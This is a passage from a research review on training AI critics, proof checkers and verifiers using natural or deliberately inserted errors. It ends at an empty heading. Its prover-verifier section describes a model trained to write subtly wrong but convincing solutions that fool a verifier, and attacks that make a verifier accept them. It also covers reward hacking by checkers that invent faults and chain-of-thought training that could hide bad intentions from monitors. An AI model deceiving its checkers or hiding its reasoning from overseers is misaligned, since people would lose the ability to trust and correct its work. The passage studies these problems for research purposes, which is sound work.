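In mathematics, an even cruder kind of inserted error has worked. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2025) used preference training to teach models to favor correct solution steps over wrong ones. The correct steps came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The wrong steps came either from replacing every digit in the correct step with a random one or from asking a weaker model to write the step.

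In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The correct first step is "48/2 = 24", and the corrupted version is "32/4 = 19". A person or model would be unlikely to make that mistake. The weaker model correctly wrote that she sold 24 clips in May, so training on a pair that marked its step as the worse one would have steered a model away from correct reasoning.

To avoid this, the researchers also randomized the digits in the weaker model's steps. Most of the "natural" errors therefore had inserted digits too, so the comparison is not really between inserted and natural errors. Preference training with Llama-7B's unaltered steps gave a score of 54.5% on GSM8K, slightly below the model's 55.4% before that training.

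| Source of the wrong steps | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AQuA (harder algebra) | ARC (science questions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | 55.4% | 30.7% | 75.6% |
| Correct steps with random digits | 58.9% | 35.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-7B's steps with random digits | 56.1% | 30.7% | 77.1% |

These scores are for Falcon2-11B. Corrupting the correct steps worked better on both mathematics tests, and using the weaker model worked slightly better on science. The difference on science was about 12 questions out of 1,172, and it disappeared when the researchers took their training problems from AQuA instead of GSM8K.

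Random digits may work because the correct and flawed steps are otherwise identical, so the model has to attend to the numbers to tell them apart. That would be useful practice for arithmetic but not for spotting an unjustified assumption. The tests also measured only whether models solved problems, not whether they could find mistakes.

### Critiques of answers that were already wrong

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, used only accidental errors. They took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational websites, about two thirds of it mathematics. Language models had extracted and rewritten the answers, and many were wrong. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, judging about 56% of them correct. The researchers then trained models to write the critique when given the question and answer.

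One answer, about cell division, included the claim that mitosis helps to produce eggs and sperm. GPT-4o's critique identified meiosis as the correct process and described the rest of the answer as mostly right.

For comparison, the researchers trained other models to imitate answers instead of critiquing them. All the models then solved problems directly, without writing a critique first. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests:

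| Training on 50,000 examples | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 37.8% |
| Imitating the original answers | 35.1% |
| Imitating answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4% |
| Imitating GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4% |
| Writing GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1% |

Critique training also beat the best form of imitation on two other models, by 3.5 and 10.4 points. A version with shorter critiques still scored 55.2%, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain the gain, though critiques tend to be longer than answers and may give the model more to learn from. The training worked even though the researchers found mistakes in about 20% of the 50 critiques they checked.

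Practice at criticizing natural errors can make a model better at solving problems, but it is less clear that the errors themselves mattered. More than half of the answers were judged correct, so the model may have learned mainly from GPT-4o's explanations, whether or not the answer had a flaw. Training on critiques of correct answers alone would have helped settle this.

The training made the model better at solving problems, but the benchmarks did not measure critique. In the closest test, the trained model checked its own solutions and tried again if it found a fault. This lowered its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 78.8% to 77.9% when checking was a separate step, and to 77.2% when the model solved and checked in one go. Its checks were also unreliable. One problem was to count the possible pairings of a bowl and a glass, given four of each in different colors. The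 model approved a solution that gave the answer as 1 and rejected one that correctly gave 16.

### A proof checker that could invent faults

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model specifically to check mathematical proofs. Another DeepSeek model had written the proofs, so the errors in them were natural. The checker acts as both a critic and a verifier: it describes any faults and then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one that fails. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs in the same way, and the researchers trained the checker by reinforcement learning to match them. Its reward, as long as it used the right format, was

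1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

where *s*′ is the checker's score and *s* is the mathematician's.

A checker can earn this reward in full without finding the real error. Suppose a mathematician gives a proof 0.5 because it skips an easy case. A checker that gives 0.5 because it notices the missing case earns the full reward of 1, but so does one that gives 0.5 because of an imaginary mistake in a correct line. If someone had inserted the error, the researchers could have compared the checker's criticism with the known flaw, but here they had only the mathematician's overall score.

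To fix this, the researchers added a second model, which they call a meta-verifier. Mathematicians rated a sample of the checker's critiques on whether the faults were real and justified the score. The researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict these ratings, then multiplied the checker's reward by the predicted rating. If the meta-verifier gives the critique with the imaginary mistake a rating of 0, the checker gets no reward, even though its score was right.

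The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second model gave these ratings, so some of the improvement could come from the checker learning what that model rates highly.

The same method let the researchers label new proofs without mathematicians:

1. The checker reviews a proof many times.
2. The second model examines each critique that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the critique is valid.
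3. If enough of the critiques giving the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique reports a valid fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining unclear cases or send them to a mathematician.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the mathematicians entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with theirs. The checker's scores served as the reward for training a model to write proofs. As that model improved, the mistakes left in its proofs became harder to find, so the process supplied harder errors without anyone having to invent them.

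The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the experts who graded its proofs. This shows that a useful checker can be trained without inserted errors. The researchers did not test whether inserted errors would have made this checker better or cheaper.

### Later proof checkers

Natural errors also vary, and a checker trained on one set may do badly on another. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 20,904 proofs, most of them written by four language models. Sometimes a model wrote the whole proof, and sometimes it rephrased a correct one or filled in key steps that the researchers had hidden. Filling in steps tended to produce subtle gaps that looked like human mistakes. The researchers chose where these errors could occur but left the model to make them.

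Training raised the accuracy of the researchers' largest checker from 72.5% to 82.4% on proofs that people had labeled, and that of a smaller checker from 71.6% to 76.8%. When they removed the variety in how models produced the proofs, the smaller checker scored 69.9%, lower than before training. That version had about a third as much training data, so the loss of variety may not explain the whole drop.

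Another team's checker, trained from the same starting model on about 3,000 proofs labeled entirely by people, scored 82.0% on that team's own test but 64.6% on the ProofVerifier test. The smaller ProofVerifier scored about 76% on both. Training on natural errors with human labels therefore did not guarantee that a checker would do as well on other proofs.

Models may also miss the same errors. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained a model on 236,360 examples of checking proofs and 52,016 examples of checking those checks, along with examples of writing and revising proofs. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one point above the cutoff for a gold medal. Its own checkers and a separate panel of models each estimated about 32 points. The difference came entirely from two problems on which both groups of models gave credit for proofs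 that earned only one point each from the official graders.

An error of two points is small, but it matters for training. If models label the training proofs and all miss a flaw in one, they will mark that proof as correct, and the next checker trained on those labels will learn to miss the flaw too. Running more checks doesn't help if they all fail in the same way.

Labels can also come from other sources. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its training signal for individual steps on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses experts' notes on what is wrong with each proof. A model compares a checker's complaints with these notes, and the result serves as a training reward. False complaints count against the checker, except those about steps after the first fatal error. The notes record where natural errors are, but an expert has to find each one first.

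### What inserted errors still offer

Whoever inserts an error already knows where it is. The label also stays correct even if every model overlooks the error, so training on inserted errors may help checkers catch the kinds of errors they all tend to miss. This method still requires confirming that each change is really an error, because some changes are harmless, such as BugLab's `<= -1`.

Deliberate errors also take less work to label. Replacing digits takes almost no effort, whereas Yang and colleagues needed nearly 100 hours of human checking for their 20,904 proofs. They estimate that labeling every proof by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours. They also had to reject 12 of the 30 groups of proofs they audited because people disagreed too often with the models' verdicts.

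Developers can also choose which errors to insert and how many of each. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a training set of 20,000 corrupted steps in logic problems. The templates used to corrupt the steps would have produced mostly a few common errors, such as confusing "and" with "or", so the researchers reduced the share of these and kept rarer ones, such as circular reasoning and missing premises.

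The difficulty of deliberate errors is also easier to control. BugLab's selector learned to make bugs harder as training continued, and CriticGPT's contractors aimed for bugs that the current critic missed. Accidental errors can only be collected from a model that still makes them. Sonwane and colleagues warn that their method may stop working once the agent can add features without breaking anything, and suggest having the weaker model being trained produce the bugs instead.

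## Prover-verifier games: one model trained to deceive, another to judge

Developers can train a model to make hard-to-detect errors instead of collecting them. BugLab's selector did this for small bugs, and a prover-verifier game does it for whole written solutions. Researchers train one model, the prover, to write solutions that a second model, the verifier, will score highly, even when the solutions are wrong. They keep retraining the verifier on the prover's latest solutions, so the prover has to keep finding new ways to fool it.

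*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version, run at OpenAI with GPT-4-family models on grade-school mathematics problems. Those models are long out of date, and current ones solve such problems easily. The experiment still matters because it trained one model to deceive and then checked what people and the other model had gained.

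OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) mainly aimed to make solutions legible, meaning easy to check. It reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers had made its solutions hard to follow. The model began solving each problem several ways in one response, and later wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right number. The paper also reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging ones from a less heavily trained model.

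### Completeness and soundness

The game is based on interactive proofs, an idea from theoretical computer science in which a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Anil, Zhang and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). In one of their tests, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, and the prover was trained to make it answer "yes" every time. The prover learned to send coordinates in the image, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus sign, the prover could only point to whatever looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it.

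A good outcome has two properties. Kirchner and colleagues define them as follows:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the honest prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover from the same family of models could write.

A verifier that accepts everything fails soundness, and one that rejects everything fails completeness. Neural networks won't achieve either property perfectly, so the researchers wanted a prover that was usually right and a verifier that accepted most of the prover's correct solutions and was hard to fool with limited effort.

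The outcome depends on the order of play. Anil and colleagues proved that if the prover commits to a strategy first, its best choice is to send uninformative messages. If the verifier can choose its strategy after seeing the problem, it can give the right answer without learning to check anything. The game works as intended when the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, and its strategy accounts for the prover's best response. Game theorists call a stable outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the verifier as leader.

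### What each role earns

Kirchner and colleagues used one prover with two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Let *v* be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, and let *q* be 1 if the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's reward *r*(*v*, *q*) must satisfy two conditions:

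*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 0) for all *v*₁ and *v*₂

*r*(*v*₁, 1) > *r*(*v*₂, 1) whenever *v*₁ > *v*₂

The helpful prover's role is to write correct solutions, and the sneaky prover's is to write wrong ones. A solution that suits the role always earns more reward than one that doesn't, however convincing either is. Among solutions that suit the role, more convincing ones earn more. The verifier is scored on an equal mix of helpful and sneaky solutions, and it does best by giving correct ones a 1 and wrong ones a 0.

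With these rewards, Kirchner and colleagues proved that the players are at a verifier-led equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. Roughly, if the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover could gain by writing that solution. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could gain by switching to a correct solution. In either case, the players would not be at an equilibrium.

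The theorem assumes that the prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Real language models pick their words partly at random and can follow only some of these rules, so a sneaky prover may never find a convincing wrong solution even when one exists. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The proof allows the verifier to judge every solution perfectly, which a small model does not do.

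The older guarantee is fragile too, because it depends on restricting the players' strategies. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed that when those restrictions are relaxed in Anil and colleagues' game, where the prover sends a single message, an equilibrium may not be a reliable way of checking answers, or vice versa. They proposed letting the players exchange several messages and judging the verifier by its worst-case performance.

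### One round of the game

Each round of Kirchner and colleagues' training had two phases:

1. They trained the verifier on pairs of correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, teaching it to score the correct one higher. At first, all the wrong solutions were natural errors by the original prover. In later rounds, they mixed in solutions from the provers of every earlier round.
2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems, assigning it one of the two roles at random each time. The sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw, supposedly as a study aid, and told the model not to point it out.

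Both models went back to their original weights at the start of each round. Only the verifier's training data carried over.

The reward that worked best differs from the one in the theorem. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. The reward is

- *V*′ if the solution scores above average and suits the role,
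- −*V*′ if it scores above average but doesn't suit the role,
- −1 if it scores average or below.

In one of OpenAI's example problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The sneaky prover really wrote the two wrong solutions in the table, but the muddled solution and the scores are made up. To show both roles at once, suppose each produced the same batch of solutions, with an average score of 0.5.

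| Solution | Score | *V*′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and clear: 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| Wrong: 3 × 5 = 15, then 5 × 15 = 75 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct but muddled, ending in 45 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong: 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 36 | −1.4 | −1.9 | −1 | −1 |

The sneaky prover learns to write more solutions like the one ending in 75, where the arithmetic is right but the solution makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times. It gains nothing from errors like "5 × 9 = 36", because this verifier already catches them.

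In the helpful role, the muddled but correct solution earns −1, slightly less than the convincing wrong one. The researchers deliberately broke the theorem's first condition in this way to make being convincing a higher priority than suiting the role.

In the next round, the verifier trains on pairs that include the new trick. At first it scores the correct solution 0.4 higher than the one ending in 75. The training objective converts this gap into a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−0.4), or about 60%, that the correct solution is the better one. If training widens the gap to 2.5, the probability rises to 92%. Solutions that use the wrong multiple then no longer score well, so the next sneaky prover needs a different trick.

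These errors are deliberate, but they come with less information than a bug that a contractor inserts. The researchers know that a sneaky solution is wrong because its final answer is wrong, but they don't know which step contains the error. (Self-Play Critic uses a similar game over single steps.) The verifier isn't trained to explain errors. A solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning also counts as correct, so the training doesn't discourage the kind of mistake that models made on VAIR.

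### Was the verifier harder to fool?

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues froze each one and trained a new prover purely to deceive it. They ran three attacks, each with a different reward, and measured how many training steps each took to succeed. Two of the attacks counted as successful once at least 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored the wrong ones as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third rewarded only high scores and counted as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

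The attacks generally took more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers, as measured by the computation used in their initial training, were harder to fool. When the verifier was 1/100 the size of the prover, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after the first round (round 0). When it was 1/1,000 the size, two of the three attacks kept working until round 4.

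The game made deception harder, at least for provers that learn by trial and error, but it didn't show that the verifiers were sound. A longer attack might have succeeded, and the researchers did not try other common methods, such as using the verifier's internal workings to search for text that fools it.

Resisting a sneaky prover is also different from catching natural errors. The closest test of catching natural errors used the helpful prover's solutions, half correct and half wrong. The wrong ones were accidental in the sense that training had penalized them. In later rounds, the solution the verifier scored highest was more often correct. But each round's verifier judged solutions from that round's prover, so the prover's mistakes may simply have become easier to see. The verifier had also trained on accidental errors from earlier provers, and the researchers did not train an otherwise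 identical verifier without the sneaky solutions.

The researchers also tried a version without roles, in which they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. Its wrong solutions came from exploiting the verifier's weaknesses rather than from an instruction to be wrong. The verifier became harder to fool in this way, but not always more resistant to the other two attacks. Training a prover specifically to be wrong may therefore have broadened the verifier's resistance, although the researchers tuned the two versions separately and neither thoroughly.

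Hammond and Adam-Day tested several prover-verifier games on code with inserted bugs. They took two working solutions to each programming problem and used GPT-4o-mini to put a subtle bug into one of them. The typical bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o then acted as the prover, and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier that had to decide whether a program was correct. In the best games, the verifier was about 11% more accurate than one trained alone.

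Some of this gain came from a weak comparison. The lone verifier trained only on its own correct guesses, which made it accept programs less and less often. When the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the true answers during training, it became much more accurate. The test bugs were also inserted in the same way as the training bugs, so the experiment gives no evidence of transfer to natural bugs.

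### Subtler flaws, and what people noticed

The sneaky prover's early solutions were often absurd. One responded to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade were left unsold with remarks about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the families of women who sell it. By round 3, a solution could be sensible except for one step. In one problem, two flatmates were splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of rooms, at $50 for a gallon that covers 400 square feet. The prover correctly added up the areas, then gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It rounded this up to four gallons and got $100 for each flatmate. The correct answer is three gallons and $75 each.

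To measure how sneaky solutions changed over the rounds, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of them. The average rating rose, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. This suggests that the errors became confined to a smaller part of each solution, though GPT-4 could still find them.

The researchers also tested whether solutions written for a small verifier would be easier for people to check. In their main study, 75 people judged solutions from the helpful prover and from comparison models, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator. Over the rounds, people became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions, and many more of them were correct.

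People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. The pilot had only 10 participants, who got one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could have produced the same fall, although practice would have raised accuracy. The abstract reports the fall alongside the result about helpful solutions without mentioning that the latter has better support.

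If sneaky solutions fool people and not only small models, they could be useful for training critics. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this but did not try it. The sneaky model would replace the contractors who inserted bugs for CriticGPT, but developers would have to keep a model that is skilled at deception, which is itself dangerous.

### When the game breaks down

The verifier has to be much weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Training went similarly for verifiers between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's size. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. For example, one response to the problem about Shawna's father kept announcing useful definitions, then gave the answer as 385 dollars.

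When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They acknowledge that better training settings might have fixed the problem at both extremes.

The game can also fail if the two roles develop different writing styles. Most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier could score well just by recognizing which role wrote a solution. The traces left by inserting a flaw raise the same worry, but in this game the model making the errors can keep changing its style.

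The researchers checked for this by training a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. It could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance by the last, so the obvious differences in style had mostly disappeared.

They had less success with another reward, which gave any solution that didn't suit the role a fixed penalty and otherwise used the verifier's score. Unlike the reward in the worked example, this one broadly follows the theorem's conditions. But the two roles' styles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need more steps to succeed in later rounds. The researchers think this reward lets each role quickly settle into its own style, because writing a wrong answer already avoids the penalty, even if it is unconvincing. With the better reward, a wrong answer that scores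 below average still earns −1, so the sneaky prover has to write something the verifier scores well, which tends to look like a correct solution.

### The price of checkable solutions

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, and according to OpenAI it improved about half as much. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The name builds on *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), which uses "performance tax" for any ability a model loses when developers align it.

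Several things may have contributed to the loss. The prover had to use the same written steps to solve the problem and to explain the solution to a much weaker model, and the steps that work best for solving may explain the solution poorly. The reward penalized correct solutions that the verifier rated unconvincing. The helpful and sneaky roles also shared weights, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round.

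The comparison could also exaggerate the legibility tax. The model trained for correctness was more legible earlier in its training, so stopping sooner might have given a better balance between accuracy and legibility. Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

Newer models show some sign of a similar trade-off. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models. They gave two small models longer and longer openings of each chain and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was weak, at −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which tied for third on accuracy, ranked first.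 The study measured a different kind of legibility from the 2024 game. It used only reasoning that had reached the right answer, so the helpfulness scores don't show how well a small model could reject a wrong solution.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a clear explanation. Safety is another reason to separate the two tasks. Developers can read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, but if they train the chain of thought to please a reader, the model may learn to leave those signs out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

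### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split the prover's job between two models. They first train a solver only to get right answers, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution and plays one of two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. The sneaky translator also sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. As before, a smaller verifier trains on the results of each round.

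This requires a change to the definition of completeness. In the 2024 game, a prover that got any problem wrong was incomplete. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. If the solver wrongly calculates that Shawna's father is 75, the faithful translator should still give 75 as the answer, and the verifier should reject it. Kim and Lee prove that at an equilibrium the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and that soundness and the new kind of completeness hold. Their proof also assumes that there is a verifier that classifies every solution correctly.

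In the theorem's version of the game, a faithful translator gets a higher reward for making even the solver's mistakes convincing. In training, Kim and Lee reverse the sign of the reward when the solver is wrong, so among translations that score above average, the more convincing ones get lower rewards.

The researchers used Llama-2-7b-chat, a small and dated model, as both solver and translator, and the even smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They also ran their own version of the 2024 game with the same models. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

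| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, losing only about one problem in 1,024. But the design nearly guarantees this, because the faithful translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and tells it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time on test problems. "Faithful" refers only to the final answer, so the translator could invent a tidy argument unrelated to how the solver reached that answer and still count as faithful.

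The ordinary game's score probably overstates how much the separation helped. It was about 35 points below the trained solver's, while Kim and Lee put the drop in the 2024 experiment at only about 20 points, from 80% to 60%. They acknowledge that their ordinary prover had no chain of thought before its explanation, and that this could be another main cause of the loss. Giving that prover a chain of thought would show how much of the gain comes from having a separate translator.

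The sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, but they say that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and better structured.

One of their samples shows how a shorter version can be worse. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gave the 42 and the 126, then "168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gave the same two numbers and stopped at "126". Both translations left out the addition, the only step that would have shown a reader which answer was right.

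## Self-Play Critic: an error maker and an error finder trained against each other

In OpenAI's prover-verifier game, the researchers knew that a sneaky solution was wrong but not which step was wrong. *SPC*, short for Self-Play Critic (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes a similar game over single steps. A generator rewrites one correct step of a mathematics solution as a wrong one, and a critic has to judge whether the step is correct and explain why. In self-play, a model improves by competing against a copy of itself, and here the generator and the critic both began as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, now dated model.

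Self-Play Critic was meant to train a critic without paying people to label steps. Labels are expensive, and those made for one model's mistakes may not suit the mistakes later models make.

### The human labels at the start

The method still needs human labels to start. They come from PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 solution steps written by GPT models, which OpenAI had people mark as correct or incorrect. The errors in PRM800K are natural, and it often contains both a correct and an incorrect next step for the same partial solution. Chen and colleagues used these pairs to teach the generator. GPT-4 described how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one, choosing from five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition. The generator learned to imitate about 13,000 of these conversions, so its earliest inserted errors were modeled on natural ones.

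To produce training data for the critic, a reasoning model from DeepSeek wrote long critiques of PRM800K steps, and GPT-4o shortened them. The researchers kept the 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels and trained the critic to reproduce them. The game that followed needed no more step labels, but it still needed the final answer to every problem.

### One step through the loop

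This made-up example is easier than most of the problems in the training data. A bag holds four red balls and six blue ones, and someone draws two without putting the first one back. What is the probability that both are red?

1. A third model, the solver, works through the problem and gets the right answer, 2/15. The researchers pick one of its steps at random: "One red ball is gone, so the second is red with probability 3/9."
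2. The generator reads the problem, the solution so far and this step. It picks a type of error, here a misread condition, and writes a new step: "The second ball is also red with probability 4/10."
3. The solver finishes the solution many times from each version of the step. Suppose it reaches 2/15 in 14 of 16 attempts from the original step and in none from the new one. The new step counts as wrong, because the solver succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original and always failed from the replacement.
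4. The critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the new step, without seeing the original. It writes a short analysis that ends in a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".
5. If the critic calls the step incorrect, it earns 1 and the generator earns −1. If it accepts the step, the rewards are reversed.
6. After collecting thousands of results, the researchers train both models on them by reinforcement learning. They mix correct steps into the critic's data, so a critic that objects to everything loses half the time or so.

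The generator also loses if its step fails the test in stage 3. If the solver had reached 2/15 even once from the new step, the critic would never have received that step.

Only the verdict earns a reward, so the critic can win by rejecting a wrong step for a made-up reason, as DeepSeek's proof checker could at first. Chen and colleagues did not add a second model to rate the critiques, and their benchmarks also score only verdicts. But they publish one example where the critic accepted a faulty step before self-play training and correctly explained the fault afterward.

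### Errors defined by their consequences

The test in stage 3 addresses a weakness of earlier methods, which sometimes labeled a harmless change as an error. The test also matters for the generator's training. The share of the generator's steps that made the solver fail rose from about 21.5% before the game to 33.6% after two rounds. When the researchers left failed attempts out of the generator's training, the share dropped to 12.1%.

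But the test measures whether a step derails a particular solver, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is wrong. If the solver notices a real error and recovers, the researchers discard it. The critic therefore gets no practice catching bad reasoning that still leads to the right answer, as in OpenAI's game. Some of its examples of correct steps may also be flawed.

A true but unhelpful step could also lead the solver to fail and so be counted as an error. Luck matters too, especially when the solver makes few attempts. If the solver has a 30% chance of success from a new step, it will fail four times in a row 24% of the time, but 16 times in a row only 0.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't report how many attempts they used.

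### Results on natural errors

The researchers tested the critic on three sets of human-labeled steps, half of them correct and half wrong, so guessing would score 50%. All the errors were natural. ProcessBench has solutions from 12 models, and PRM800K has a test portion separate from the training data. DeltaBench differs most from the training data because its steps come from reasoning models' long chains of thought, while the game used short solutions.

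Practice on inserted errors transferred to all three benchmarks. Over two rounds of the game, the critic's average score rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K and from 54.9% to 60.5% on DeltaBench. Training the critic to imitate critiques of human-labeled steps had already raised these scores by 8, 18 and 7 points, so the game accounted for a little under half of the total improvement on ProcessBench and DeltaBench and about a fifth on PRM800K.

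The averages hide a large change in what the critic got right.

| Critic | PRM800K: correct steps accepted | PRM800K: wrong steps caught | DeltaBench: correct steps accepted | DeltaBench: wrong steps caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any training | 24.1% | 81.6% | 21.8% | 74.7% |
| After imitating critiques | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| After one round of the game | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
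| After two rounds | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

On DeltaBench, self-play reduced the share of wrong steps the critic caught from 64.0% to 52.8%. The average rose only because the critic accepted many more of the correct steps.

A critic can change in this way just by becoming more lenient, without becoming more skilled. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* that a model's strictness can be changed without training. They recorded the model's internal state just before it correctly rejected a wrong step and just before it mistakenly accepted one, then averaged the difference. When they added this difference to the model's state as it checked other solutions, it caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. A similar change in the other direction had the opposite effect.

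The critic in Self-Play Critic became more lenient, but it also got better at telling wrong steps from correct ones. Before the game, it objected to 64.0% of the wrong steps on DeltaBench and 54.1% of the correct ones, a gap of about 10 points. Afterward, it objected to 52.8% and 31.8%, a gap of 21 points. Leniency alone would not be expected to double the gap. The improvement reduced false alarms but did not lead the critic to find more errors.

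Whether that is an improvement depends on how the critic is used. Suppose a chain of thought has 1,000 steps, 50 of them wrong. At the DeltaBench rates, the critic would catch 32 errors and raise 514 false alarms before self-play training, and catch 26 errors and raise 302 false alarms after it. Someone who needs to catch as many errors as possible might prefer the earlier version, but both versions raise too many false alarms for a person to check every objection.

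On PRM800K, the critic first became stricter rather than more lenient. After one round, it caught 86.1% of the wrong steps but accepted fewer correct ones. The second round mostly reversed this. By the end, acceptance of correct steps had risen by 7 points and detection of wrong ones by less than 3. The researchers don't give separate figures for ProcessBench, where the average rose most.

ProcessBench is also no longer a hard test. According to *OPV* (2025), most long-reasoning models have an F1 score above 90% at detecting whether a ProcessBench solution contains an error. The solutions come from models that don't reason at length before answering, and the mistakes in them tend to be elementary.

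The critic was also useful for checking each step of another model's solution as it was written. The solver rewrote any step that the critic rejected, up to five times. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 500 competition problems from 78.0% to 83.0%. Taking the most common answer from five attempts without the critic gave 82.0%, and combining the two methods gave 85.2%. On the harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the critic didn't help the strongest solver, whose score fell from 53.8% to 52.6%.

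### Would more natural errors have worked as well?

Chen and colleagues compared their critic with a verifier trained only on PRM800K's human labels. The verifier scored 69.7% on ProcessBench, 73.6% on PRM800K and 58.5% on DeltaBench, lower than the final critic on all three. It had far more labeled data than the critic, about 264,000 examples according to *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025).

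The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the critic's better result to inserted errors. The verifier started from a different model, specialized in mathematics, and gave a score without reasoning first. The critic had learned to reason from a DeepSeek model that itself scored 75.2% on ProcessBench. A fairer comparison would train the pre-game critic with the same reinforcement learning, but replace the game's inserted errors with an equal number of additional natural ones. PRM800K has more than enough unused natural errors for this test, but the researchers did not run it.

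### Paired critiques and even opponents

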